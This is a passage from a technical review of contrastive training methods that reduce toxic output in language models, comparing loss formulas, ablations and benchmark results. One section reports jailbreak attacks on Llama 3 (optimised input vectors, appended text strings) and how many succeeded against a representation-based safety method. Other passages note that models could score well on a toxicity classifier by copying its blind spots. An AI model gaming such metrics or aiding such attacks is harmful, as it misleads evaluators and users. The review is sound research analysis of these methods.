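The weight β sets how much the toxic sentences count. The formula has the same form as InfoNCE but compares perplexities instead of vectors. This makes it more direct than a loss such as SimCTG's, because a sentence's perplexity depends only on the probabilities the model gives its words, and those probabilities also determine what the model writes.

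Suppose a sentence has three plain versions with perplexities of 3, 4 and 5, and two toxic versions with perplexities of 5 and 6. The average perplexity of the plain versions is 4.

| Version | Perplexity | Distance from average | Closeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Plain | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Plain | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Toxic | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Toxic | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |

The plain scores add up to 1.74 and the toxic ones to 0.50. With β at 1, the fraction is 1.74 / 2.24, or 0.78, and the loss is about 0.25. If training raises the perplexities of the toxic versions to 8 and 9, their scores add up to 0.03 and the loss falls to about 0.01.

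The gradient for a toxic sentence y shows how hard training pushes it:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\phi(y)}=-\operatorname{sign}(\phi(y)-c)\,\frac{\beta\,a(y)}{\sum_{x\in P}a(x)+\beta\sum_{x\in N}a(x)}$$

In the example, the push on the toxic sentence has a strength of 0.06 when the sentence's perplexity is 6, and 0.004 once it reaches 9. Training therefore has little effect on a toxic sentence when its perplexity is a few points away from that of the plain ones, which should limit the damage to the rest of the model.

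### Problems with the formula

The gradient can have the wrong sign because the formula uses the absolute distance from the average perplexity. A toxic sentence two points below the average counts the same as one two points above. If the toxic versions in the example had perplexities of 3 and 2, the loss would still be 0.25, although their perplexities would be lower than those of most of the plain versions. Training would then lower them further, making the toxic versions more likely.

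How often this happens depends on where the toxic sentences start. Klein and Nabi report that untreated Mistral-7B has a perplexity of 5.04 on toxic text and 3.03 on neutral text, so most toxic sentences probably start above the average, though some surely do not. Hosseini and colleagues measured the logarithm of perplexity on SafeNLP's own sentences. For the GPT-2 family, it averaged 3.45 on benign sentences and 3.67 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in both groups. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random harmful sentence has lower perplexity than a random benign one about 44% of the time. Toxic and neutral paraphrases of a single sentence should overlap less, because they share a subject and the toxic ones are openly abusive. Still, for toxic sentences it would be safer to count only the distance above the average.

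The formula also does nothing to keep the plain sentences likely. The 2024 version lists lowering their perplexity as an aim, but the loss only pulls their perplexities towards each other. Adding the same amount to every perplexity in the example leaves the loss at 0.25. Doubling every perplexity reduces it to 0.11, because the gaps double too. A model could therefore lower its loss by getting worse at predicting all the sentences. Comparing the logarithms of the perplexities would remove the benefit from doubling, since doubling would then add the same amount to every logarithm.

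The number of sentences on each side changes what the loss does. With a single plain version, the average is that version's own perplexity, so its distance is always zero and there is nothing to pull together. If there is also only one toxic version, and β is 1, the loss reduces to

$$\log\big(1+e^{-|g|}\big)$$

where g is the gap between the two perplexities. DPO applies almost the same function to a gap in log probabilities, measured relative to the original model, and the ACL version compares the method with DPO, PPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO. With seven versions on each side, the average is steadier, and one odd paraphrase has less influence. For the 2024 version, Klein and Nabi tried equal groups of one to nine sentences. Depending on the model, good settings were five on each side, or two or three plain versions against seven or eight toxic ones.

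Finally, it is unclear which formula they used. The ACL version divides every closeness score by a temperature τ, so τ cancels out of the fraction and has no effect. The 2024 version puts the temperature inside the exponential, where a value of 0.2 would lower the loss in the first example from 0.25 to 0.007, leaving almost no loss for training to reduce. They searched over six temperatures and chose 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that the temperature did have an effect in their code.

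But the 2024 formula cannot be right either, because its exponent has no minus sign. Minimising that loss would pull the toxic sentences towards the average and push the plain ones away. The pseudocode in the same version also omits the minus sign in front of the logarithm, and the two omissions cancel out. The ACL version has the minus sign in the exponent, but its pseudocode still lacks the one in front of the logarithm, so following it literally would train a model in the wrong direction. The 2024 version also lists 0 as a value of β, although it defines β as e^α, which is never zero. The listed values of 0, 0.5 and 3.5 are probably values of α, which would make β about 1, 1.6 and 33.

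These are most likely misprints, since the results show that training moved in the intended direction. The absolute distance appears in both versions, so it is probably intentional. The public code repository may not answer these questions, because REUSE (2025), a licence-checking service, counted only one file in it in October 2025.

### Training on one side only

To test a model, Klein and Nabi give it a harmful sentence from SafeNLP and let it continue for up to 128 tokens at a low temperature. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, then labels the output as toxic or not. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

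| Training sentences | Toxic outputs (%) | Problem with the output |
|---|---|---|
| None (untreated) | 33.1 | |
| Plain versions only | 65.1 | Copies the toxic input |
| Toxic versions only | 0.0 | Collapses to single characters |
| Both | 4.3 | |

Training on the plain versions alone almost doubled toxicity. The model had learned to repeat its input, which in the test consists of hateful sentences, and nothing in the plain versions discourages this. In the UniDetox study, training on plain GPT-2 XL samples reduced toxicity, perhaps because the samples were general text or because the models trained on them in the ordinary way.

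Training on the toxic versions alone gave a perfect score because the model had stopped writing sentences. This is degeneration in its purest form.

The collapse happens because perplexity has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it, and because even a vicious sentence consists mostly of ordinary words. In the invented pair "Your brother is a quiet man" and "Your brother is a pathetic man", a model can make the second sentence more surprising by lowering the probability of "pathetic", but also by lowering that of "brother", "is" and "man". If it must also keep the first sentence likely, it can lower only the probability of "pathetic". The plain sentences thus protect the words that both versions share, but only loosely, because the formula ties the perplexities of the plain sentences to each other and not to any particular level.

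The printed loss cannot produce the two one-sided runs, however. Without toxic sentences, the fraction is always 1 and the loss is always 0, so the model would learn nothing. Without plain sentences, there is no average to measure from. Klein and Nabi must have used a different objective for these runs, and the outcome may depend on which one. A penalty on toxic sentences that shrank as their perplexity rose, as it does in the full loss, might not have destroyed the model.

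The ablation is good evidence that the method needs both kinds of sentence. It gives less support to the ideas that the contrastive formula and the pairing are important. A comparison with ordinary training on the plain versions plus a capped penalty on the toxic ones could test the formula. The abstract of the ACL version describes the toxic versions as "hard negatives", close to the plain ones in both meaning and probability, and calls them central to the method. Pairing each neutral sentence with a toxic version of a different sentence would show whether the match in meaning matters. The probabilities are not especially close, with perplexities of 5.04 and 3.03. The formula gives a toxic and a plain sentence with those values a starting loss of only 0.13.

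Those two perplexities also show that high perplexity on toxic text is not enough to prevent toxic output. The average was already high for untreated Mistral-7B, yet a third of its outputs were toxic. The test begins with a hateful sentence, which makes a hateful continuation much more likely than it would be on its own.

### Results on other models

Klein and Nabi want models to discuss sensitive subjects in civil language rather than avoid them altogether. They therefore also measure how similar each output is to its input, using the cosine similarity of sentence vectors from a separate network.

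A developer can use the method to fine-tune either the model that writes the text or a second model that rewrites the first one's output. In the experiments, the second model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs reported in the 2024 version of the paper, with the similarity in brackets.

| Model | Untreated | Fine-tuned | Output rewritten by fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct |
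|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 58.9 (0.67) | 30.6 (0.40) | 15.1 (0.54) |
| Llama-2-7B | 76.9 (0.84) | 10.9 (0.24) | 20.4 (0.66) |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 (0.48) | 4.7 (0.47) | 7.8 (0.43) |

Fine-tuning reduced toxicity by about 86% in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but by only 48% in Falcon-7B, which still produced toxic text nearly a third of the time. It also reduced the rate of toxic output in Mistral-7B-Instruct from 22.2% to 1.9%.

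High similarity isn't always good, because a model can score high by repeating its input. Untreated Llama-2-7B had the highest similarity for this reason, and the repetition also explains much of its toxicity. After fine-tuning, its similarity was the lowest in the table, so some of the improvement may come from changing the subject. Mistral-7B is the most convincing case because its toxicity fell sharply while its similarity hardly changed, which suggests that it probably neither began to copy its input nor drifted off topic. The ablation also used Mistral-7B, and the one-sided runs might have turned out differently on Llama-2-7B, which was already copying its input before training.

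The improvement in Mistral-7B was fairly even across the 13 groups in SafeNLP. Toxicity fell by between 80% (statements about Jewish people) and 92% (Native Americans). Women were the most frequent target both before (52.9%) and after (7.1%) fine-tuning.

Rewriting worked better than direct fine-tuning for Falcon-7B and worse for the other two models. It's hard to say how much of its effect comes from the contrastive loss, because the experiment seems to lack a proper control. According to the paper, an untreated Mistral-7B-Instruct did the rewriting in the baseline, but the baseline's toxicity and similarity are identical to those of Mistral-7B's own output without rewriting. A control matters because much of HSPD's effect came from the rewriting instruction alone.

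Some of the published examples are less reassuring than the numbers, because the replies contain no insults but still go along with the prejudice in the input. One input accuses a Mexican colleague of dealing drugs and planning to steal from work. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B replies that it is not sure whether he is a drug dealer or is going to steal, which repeats both accusations as open questions. When the input is a joke about why Mexico does badly at the Olympics, the model answers that Mexico isn't known for having many people involved in such activities.

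HateBERT may well miss replies like these. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen*, the collection behind SafeNLP, to contain toxicity that classifiers overlook, and 98.2% of its statements have no slurs or swear words. For about 14,000 of the 274,000 statements, they used a version of HateBERT to steer the writing so that it would classify toxic statements as harmless and harmless ones as toxic. If some of those toxic statements are among the test prompts, a model could copy them word for word and still get a good score. Inflated scores for models that copy could hide some of the method's benefit as well as some of its failures.

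### Costs to other abilities

Klein and Nabi tested Mistral-7B on ten benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, and its average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 60.7%. Scores rose slightly on two benchmarks and stayed the same on one. The largest loss was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. Accuracy on a test of logical reasoning fell from 31% to 29%, and the rest changed by one point at most. So the model did not become worse at predicting everything, a shortcut that the formula allows, or at least not by enough for these tests to detect.

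In most of the ten tests, a model chooses between given answers, which shows little about how well it writes. Only TriviaQA and GSM8K require it to produce the answer itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 35% to 34%.

The effect of fine-tuning on the instruction-following model's scores is unknown. After fine-tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 57.4%, with only 51% on TriviaQA. The paper compares these results with those of the ordinary Mistral-7B and gives no scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct before fine-tuning, so the gap may come partly or entirely from the instruction training.

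By design, the method raises the model's perplexity on abusive text, which makes it worse at modelling such text. This could matter if a developer wants to use the model to moderate comments, translate threats for a court or quote a hate-filled speech accurately. The ten benchmarks do not cover these tasks.

### Where the labels enter

Human labels determined which sentences Vicuna received, although Klein and Nabi describe the method as self-supervised and nobody labelled the sentences Vicuna wrote. Hosseini and colleagues took SafeNLP's sentences from a human-annotated part of ToxiGen. Three crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very harmful) and identified the group it was about. The dataset keeps the 6,541 sentences for which all three identified the same group. The benign ones became the starting sentences for training, which puts the method on the top rung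 of the ladder.

Without labels, the method could get the polarity wrong. About half of ToxiGen is toxic, so roughly half of the starting sentences would be hateful, as would many of their "plain" paraphrases, and the method would pull them together as positive samples. A developer could avoid most of this problem by starting from ordinary web text, where only a few per cent is toxic, but those sentences would match the test less closely.

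The training data closely resembles the test data. Training starts from benign sentences, and harmful sentences from the same dataset serve as the test prompts. The two sets don't overlap, but GPT-3 wrote both, about the same 13 groups and in a similar style. Hartvigsen and colleagues had prompted it with curated examples, taking the harmful ones from hate forums and Reddit. When Vicuna turns a benign sentence about Muslims into an abusive one, the result probably resembles a harmful sentence about Muslims in the test. Low toxicity on SafeNLP is therefore weak evidence that the model would avoid other kinds of toxicity, such as insults between gamers or threats against a neighbour. RealToxicityPrompts, which draws its prompts from across the web, would be a harder test of whether the training carries over.

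The toxic side depends on Vicuna, which corresponds to rung 4. Klein and Nabi say that the toxic rewrites require a model trained on an uncensored corpus that contains toxic content. In a similar model, QuixiAI's *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored*, "uncensored" means that the developer removed moralising answers from the training data so that the chatbot would not learn to refuse. Somebody therefore had to decide which answers counted as moralising, though this is a much weaker kind of label than one for toxicity.

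An ordinary safety-trained chatbot might refuse the toxic prompt or give a mild answer, leaving the loss with little to contrast. The method also depends on what Vicuna treats as "very toxic". If that is mainly open insults, a politely worded stereotype could end up among the plain versions, where training does nothing to discourage it.

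## Ablations of losses whose pairs a toxicity classifier picks

Klein and Nabi relied on a chatbot to write abuse when asked. A developer can instead let a model write freely and sort the results with a classifier. The classifier's scores then determine which texts go on the toxic side, at least for the kinds of toxicity it recognises, and the method moves to rung 5 of the ladder. But a developer with such scores could also just train on the clean texts, as Wang and colleagues did with SGEAT, so a contrastive term is worth adding only if it does better than that.

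### Training a model to clean its prompt

A language model tends to continue in the tone of its prompt, so a toxic prompt works against any method that suppresses toxic words. *Detoxify Language Model Step-by-Step* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a model to clean the prompt before continuing it. The model labels the prompt as toxic or safe, copies it with any toxic words masked, fills in the masked words and continues the new version. In one example, "idiots always misunderstand this point" becomes "people always misunderstand this point". A later version of the paper renamed the method CMD (context-aware model self-detoxification) and added a contrastive loss.

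The "self" in the name refers to what the model can do after training. Before training, most models were bad at the first step. With a few examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B recognised only 29% of toxic comments and GPT-2 XL 23%, although Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, recognised 82%. Tang and colleagues therefore used other tools to build the training data. They trained a small network to find toxic phrases, using Perspective API's scores on 10,000 comments. A second model filled the gaps left by removing those phrases, and a language model wrote the continuations. They regenerated any text that was still toxic up to five times, and discarded it if that failed. This produced 15,000 training examples, two thirds of them with toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

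The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{con}$$

The first part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which trains the model to reproduce the steps and the continuation. The second part compares several candidate continuations of the same prompt. Perspective API ranks them by toxicity, the least toxic becomes the positive sample, and training pushes the model away from the others. Tang and colleagues set α to 1, which gives the two parts equal weight. A ranking always puts some candidate first, so if all the candidates are harmless, the contrast may reflect little more than noise in the classifier.

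Tang and colleagues trained models with and without the contrastive term, but they show the results only in a chart. They describe toxicity as "significantly reduced" and text quality as "slightly affected".

The method in the first version of the paper had no contrastive term, so the two versions' numerical results allow a rough comparison with and without one. Both versions used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 XL and Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters.

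| Model | Contrastive term | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No | 0.20 | 1.96 | 17.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | 0.18 | 0.32 | 30.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL | No | 0.20 | 1.40 | 13.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Yes | 0.22 | 0.20 | 37.0 |

Toxicity probability fell by about 85% in both models, while expected maximum toxicity hardly changed. Perplexity rose sharply, but much of the rise probably comes from a change in how it was measured, because the perplexity of SGEAT, a comparison method, also nearly doubled between the two versions, from 16.8 to 33.0. Other details of the training and scoring may also have changed, so the table is only weak evidence for the contrastive term.

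Another experiment shows that cleaning the prompt alone does not reduce toxicity as much as CMD does. Tang and colleagues replaced CMD's first steps with separate tools and let a model without CMD training continue the cleaned prompts. One set of tools produced prompts with an average toxicity of 0.12, slightly below CMD's 0.15, but the expected maximum toxicity of the continuations was 0.38, compared with 0.18 for CMD. Training therefore also makes the continuations less toxic. Some of that effect may come from imitating filtered text, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the contrastive loss.

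The absolute figures should be read with care. The paper describes a test set of 9,000 toxic and 1,000 safe prompts, but its overall averages fit 1,000 toxic and 9,000 safe. Untreated GPT-2 XL, for example, has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.73 on toxic prompts, 0.25 on safe ones and 0.30 overall. Its toxicity probability on safe prompts is 2.2%, whereas Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2, so the two research teams probably counted toxic output differently.

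### A margin between toxic and safe replies

*Click* provides a much clearer test of the contrastive term. Chujie Zheng and colleagues used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters, and a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Human annotators had labelled every message as safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained a classifier on these labels.

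For each conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 possible replies and the classifier sorted them into safe and toxic. Zheng and colleagues used only this yes-or-no decision, since they did not trust the classifier's exact scores. They then paired each toxic reply y⁻ with a safe reply y⁺ to the same conversation x, using at most five pairs per conversation. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{LM}+\alpha\max\{0,\ \gamma+\log P(y^-\mid x)-\log P(y^+\mid x)\}$$

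where the first term is ordinary training on the non-toxic messages. The weight α was 0.5 and the margin γ was 20.

Suppose the toxic reply has a log probability of −30 and the safe one −34. With a margin of 20, the contrastive term is 20 − 30 + 34 = 24. If training moves the toxic reply to −47 and the safe one to −27, the safe reply is about 485 million times as likely as the toxic one. The term is then zero, and the pair has no further effect. Until a pair reaches the margin, the term's gradient with respect to the two log probabilities stays the same size. In the contrastive perplexity loss, the gradient shrinks as the safe reply becomes more likely relative to the toxic one.

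The loss uses the log probability of the whole reply, so the model can reach the margin by making a single word very unlikely. In "You are an idiot", lowering the probability of "idiot" is enough, and the probability of "You are an" can stay the same. Unlikelihood training, an older method, instead lowers the probability of every token in a toxic text.

The next table gives results for 25 replies to each test conversation. The replies' toxicity results come from the classifier, and their perplexity comes from a larger BlenderBot model.

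| Training | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic messages only | 45.0 | 5.2 |
| Click | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Click, random safe reply | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Click, random choice among less likely safe replies | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Click, least likely safe reply | 20.0 | 7.4 |

Adding the contrastive term reduced toxicity probability from 45.0% to 8.4%, with a modest loss of fluency. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that a contrastive loss reduces toxicity more than training on clean text does. However, the classifier that picked the pairs also scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. The contrastive versions were trained on BlenderBot's own replies as well as the human conversations. A model trained on its own safe replies, without the toxic ones, would have been a better control, especially since SGEAT reduced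 toxicity this way.

Unlikelihood training reached 45.3% and Cringe, which uses token-level contrast, reached 43.7%, so penalising toxic text token by token barely helped. The difference may come from the losses or from which toxic texts each method used.

The last four rows test the rule for choosing pairs. Zheng and colleagues rank the replies by how likely the model is to write them, and pair each toxic reply with the next safe one below it. If replies 1, 4 and 6 are safe and the others toxic, replies 2 and 3 are both paired with reply 4, and reply 5 with reply 6. They argue that a safe reply already more likely than the toxic one doesn't need to be made more likely, and that a much less likely one may be incoherent, so training on it would teach the model to write badly.

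The second argument fits the results better than the first. Always choosing the least likely safe reply led to more than twice the toxicity probability of the standard rule, and to the highest perplexity. But choosing at random, which often selects safe replies that are already more likely than the toxic one, still achieved 94% of the full reduction in toxicity. With a margin of 20, a safe reply that is only slightly more likely still falls far short of the margin, so these pairs remain useful for training.

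Reply length may also matter. Every extra word lowers a reply's log probability, so the least likely safe reply is probably often a long one. Training on such pairs could make the model favour long replies over short ones, regardless of toxicity.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on two other tasks, and the choice of pairs affected each differently. When they trained GPT-2 Large to continue negative openings in a positive tone, careful pairing mainly protected fluency and made little difference to tone. The share of positive continuations was 86% with the standard rule, 84% with random pairs and 81% with the least likely positives, while perplexity was 57, 82 and 109 respectively.

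The other task was to reduce repetition in the smallest GPT-2, using a simple formula instead of a classifier to identify repetitive text. The share of repeated two-word sequences fell from 69% to 20% with the standard rule, but only to 35% with random pairs and 46% with the least likely positives. Repetitive text is very probable under GPT-2, so a randomly chosen varied text may often have too low a probability to make a useful comparison with it.

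### Removing one distance at a time

A contrastive loss can also act on a model's internal vectors instead of the probability of its replies. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, used such a loss to stop chatbots from helping with dangerous requests. They measured compliance with those requests, not rude language, and took their examples from datasets already labelled benign or harmful. But the loss has several parts, and they removed some of them in turn.

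The loss compares the vectors from the model being trained with those from a frozen copy of the original. It pursues four aims:

- keep benign vectors close to their original positions;
- move benign vectors away from the average harmful vector;
- draw harmful vectors together around that average;
- move harmful vectors away from their original positions.

Each aim corresponds to a distance, and the loss combines the distances in pairs. For a harmful text with original vector h and new vector h′, and with h̄′ for the average of the new harmful vectors, the loss is

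$$\max\{0,\ d(h',\bar h')-d(h',h)+m\}$$

where d is a distance and m a margin. The term reaches zero once the new vector is closer to the average than to its old position by at least the margin. A similar term covers the benign texts. A third term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the model's next-token probabilities on benign text close to the original ones.

The hardest test was an attack that adds optimised vectors directly to the model's input. Simko and colleagues tried 41 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, making six attempts at each and counting only the most harmful result. They used two classifiers, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, to determine whether the attack had succeeded.

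| Version | Successful attacks, StrongREJECT | Successful attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 37 | 41 |
| Without separating benign from harmful or drawing harmful together | 9 | 38 |
| Without separating benign from harmful | 3 | 32 |
| All four aims | 5 | 27 |
| All four aims, with harder harmful examples | 2 | 31 |

This report describes the first reduced version as the paper's main text does. The appendix gives a different pair of distances, but Simko and colleagues say they built a close relative of circuit breakers, an earlier method, and those distances would not produce one.

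Drawing the harmful vectors together helped according to both classifiers. The evidence is weaker for separating benign vectors from harmful ones, the most plainly contrastive part of the loss. Removing this part reduced successful attacks from five to three by StrongREJECT's count but raised them from 27 to 32 by HarmBench's. In a different attack, which adds a string of text to the request, removing the part raised the success rate from zero to 1.4% by both counts, which is probably a single request. These differences are so small that they could easily be chance, though Simko and colleagues conclude that the part is important.

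The classifiers disagree because they score incoherent text differently. HarmBench tends to score a reply by its first few words, even if the rest is nonsense. Simko and colleagues want the model to "break" on harmful prompts, so many replies may begin by complying and then become incoherent. In most detoxification studies this would be degeneration, but they count it as a success if the model still works normally on benign prompts.

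### Fluency, choice of pairs and diminishing returns

None of the three ablations removes the term that ties the model to ordinary text, which is cross-entropy in CMD, language modelling in Click and the Kullback–Leibler term in the work by Simko and colleagues. They therefore do not measure how much that term contributes. In the contrastive perplexity study, training on toxic sentences alone reduced Mistral-7B's output to single characters, which suggests that something similar is necessary.

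Limiting the contrast may be just as important. Simko and colleagues compared their method with RepBend, which also pushes harmful vectors away from their old positions but has no margin, so the distances can grow without limit. RepBend cut Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 75% to 49%, and its score for written answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 46% to 2%. The version of their method without separation between benign and harmful vectors resembles RepBend but has a margin, and it scored 74% on GSM8K and 45% on TruthfulQA. The two models were also trained differently in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a loss should stop pushing vectors apart once they are far enough from each other.

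Even with a margin, stronger contrast reduces fluency. When Zheng and colleagues raised either the weight or the margin, *Click* became less toxic but slightly less fluent. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports the same trade-off for two of its settings. Its method uses labelled data to separate toxic from non-toxic text inside a model.

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) try to reduce toxicity while keeping a model's output faithful, because many earlier methods had made models less truthful and less knowledgeable. Their method, dynamic loss scaling, gives the loss a weight of 1.5 when the text contains detected toxicity. With a contrastive weight of 1, however, GPT-2 was both more toxic and less faithful than the untreated model. Korkmaz and colleagues varied the contrastive weight but never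 removed a term from the loss, so their experiments do not show whether the dynamic scaling helps. They also promise an ablation of the training data, but the paper does not include one.

Better-written training texts also made the models more fluent, but not less toxic. When Tang and colleagues used ChatGPT to write CMD's training data, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 29, compared with 46 with data from their own procedure. Its expected maximum toxicity was slightly higher, at 0.19 instead of 0.17. GPT-2 XL and Flan-T5-XL showed the same pattern.

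Simko and colleagues found harder negatives by training a small attack module inside the model to bring out harmful replies. They used the resulting vectors as 30% of the harmful examples. This reduced successful attacks from five to two when scored with StrongREJECT but raised them from 27 to 31 when scored with HarmBench.

When Zheng and colleagues raised the limit from one pair per conversation to five, perplexity fell consistently but toxicity changed little. They suggest that one pair was enough to suppress toxic replies, while the additional safe replies, which the model itself had written, reinforced its usual style. The experiment adds a positive sample with every negative one, so it does not isolate the effect of more negatives. The limit also could not have gone much higher, because only about five of BlenderBot's 20 replies were toxic.

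A second round of training reduced toxicity further, but by much less than the first. Zheng and colleagues used the trained model to write new replies, paired them and trained again. Toxicity probability fell from 8.4% to 5.6%, and perplexity rose from 6.5 to 7.7. The first round had raised perplexity by about the same amount compared with training on non-toxic messages alone, but had lowered toxicity probability by almost 37 percentage points.

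## Experiments that train on a model's own judgements

CMD and Click use a toxicity classifier to sort their training texts. A chatbot that can distinguish abuse from ordinary text could do the sorting itself. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) uses this idea in a method called self-reflective detoxification (SRD). The model checks its own output, rewrites whatever it judges toxic, and trains on both versions. Other methods prompt the model for a good answer and a bad one, and assume without checking that it produced both.

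### Detecting, rewriting and training

SRD first builds a list of warning words. The model continues 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen and marks the toxic expressions in its own continuations, and the words it marks most often go on the list. For one Llama model, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". For two other models, the top five included "not". The models sometimes mark whole phrases, such as "are not capable of being civilized", and SRD counts every word in them.

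The model then continues a new set of prompts. Whenever it writes a word from the list, it answers a separate prompt about whether the text so far contains anything toxic, harmful or offensive. If it answers yes, it rewrites the text, and the two versions become a training pair. It then continues from the rewritten version, so one prompt can yield several pairs.

Zhang and colleagues train on the pairs with DPO. With x for the prompt, y⁺ for the rewritten version and y⁻ for the toxic one, the loss is

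$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The two models are identical at the start, so every pair initially has a loss of 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training triples the probability of the rewritten version while cutting that of the toxic one to a hundredth of its original value, the loss falls to 0.45.

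The main experiment used 20,000 ToxiGen prompts for training, another 4,000 for testing, and a list of 50 words. All four models had already been trained to follow instructions. Perspective API scored the output. The "false alarms" and "misses" below come from a separate test on 10,000 labelled ToxiGen texts.

| Model | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | Training pairs | Learning rate (millionths) | Toxic output before (%) | Toxic output after (%) |
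|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 19,333 | 1 | 39.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9,230 | 0.7 | 38.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5,957 | 3 | 37.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11,770 | 5 | 33.7 | 8.0 |

Toxic output fell by between 44% and 76%. The two models that were best at judging toxicity improved least, and the one that was worst improved most. Poor judgement is unlikely to have helped, but the learning rate also differed between models, and toxicity fell more at higher rates. The rate may have been too low for the two 8-billion-parameter models, since they missed almost no toxic text in the labelled test but still wrote toxic text a fifth of the time.

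Accuracy on MMLU stayed level or rose by up to four points. Perplexity rose in three of the models, most sharply in Llama-3.1-8B, where it went from 1.85 to 4.44. However, a starting value that low may be a sign of repetitive text.

The improvement carried over poorly to other text. On human-written toxic comments from ParaDetox, training on ToxiGen cut Llama-3.2-3B's toxic output by only about a fifth, from 9.2% to 7.3%, compared with three quarters on ToxiGen itself.

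In one test, the model's own judgement did as well as a classifier. Zhang and colleagues gave SRD and CMD the same 6,000 prompts and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the data each produced. Toxic output fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD's data and to 11.4% with SRD's.

The ablations are less informative. Longer warning lists generally led to less toxic models, up to about 50 words. But with Llama-3.2-3B, a five-word list produced only 514 training pairs from 6,000 prompts, while a 50-word list produced 4,621. The five-word run also used a learning rate ten times lower. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the amount of training. The ablations also don't include a model trained only on the rewritten texts, which would show whether the toxic text in each pair matters.

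Nobody labelled SRD's training pairs, but people supplied the instructions, three worked examples of polite rewriting, and the ToxiGen prompts, many of them hateful. This human input puts SRD on rung 3 of the ladder. Human labels also affected the choice of models, because Zhang and colleagues selected the four that had done well on the labelled test.

### Penalising the worst answers a model can write

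SRD learns from whatever toxic text a model happens to produce. PT-ALIGN, the method in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), instead prompts the model to write severely toxic text. The method starts from ten areas of concern, such as hate speech and fraud. The model divides each area into topics and writes instructions that might provoke a harmful answer. It then answers every instruction twice, once under rules for being harmless and once under rules for being harmful. The researchers write only the opening of each set of rules, and the model completes it. This produced 16,020 instructions, each with a safe answer and a severely toxic one.

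The model never has to judge an answer, because the rules in the prompt determine which side it belongs to. Training combines ordinary language modelling on the safe answer y⁺ with an unlikelihood term on the toxic answer y⁻. Leaving out the averaging, the loss for an instruction x is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log P(y^+_t\mid y^+_{<t},x)-\lambda\sum_{t\ge m}\log\big(1-P(y^-_t\mid y^-_{<t},x)\big)$$

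The weight λ was 0.4. The penalty on a toxic token shrinks as the token becomes less likely. Before weighting, it is 2.30 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and almost zero at 0.01.

The position m is the first one at which the two answers differ, and the penalty does not apply to the words before it. If the safe answer is "You should thank her today" and the toxic one is "You should ignore her today", "You should" is exempt, but "her today" is still penalised even though it is just as harmless.

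These are the results for LLaMA2-13B. KTO, a method related to DPO, marks each answer separately as good or bad. The harmlessness and helpfulness columns give the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model favoured the better answer. The harm score comes from a separate model that rates written answers, and lower is better.

| Training | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harm score |
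|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 81.4 | 2.21 |
| Safe answers only | 98.3 | 76.3 | 0.43 |
| Both answers, DPO | 77.6 | 79.7 | 1.12 |
| Both answers, KTO | 89.7 | 78.0 | 0.44 |
| PT-ALIGN | 98.3 | 81.4 | 0.30 |

Training on the safe answers alone matched PT-ALIGN's harmlessness and achieved 93% of its reduction in harm score. The toxic answers seem to have helped mainly by preserving helpfulness, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 59 questions, so the gain in helpfulness would be only three questions. In the Click study, adding unlikelihood training to training on non-toxic messages also gave no further benefit.

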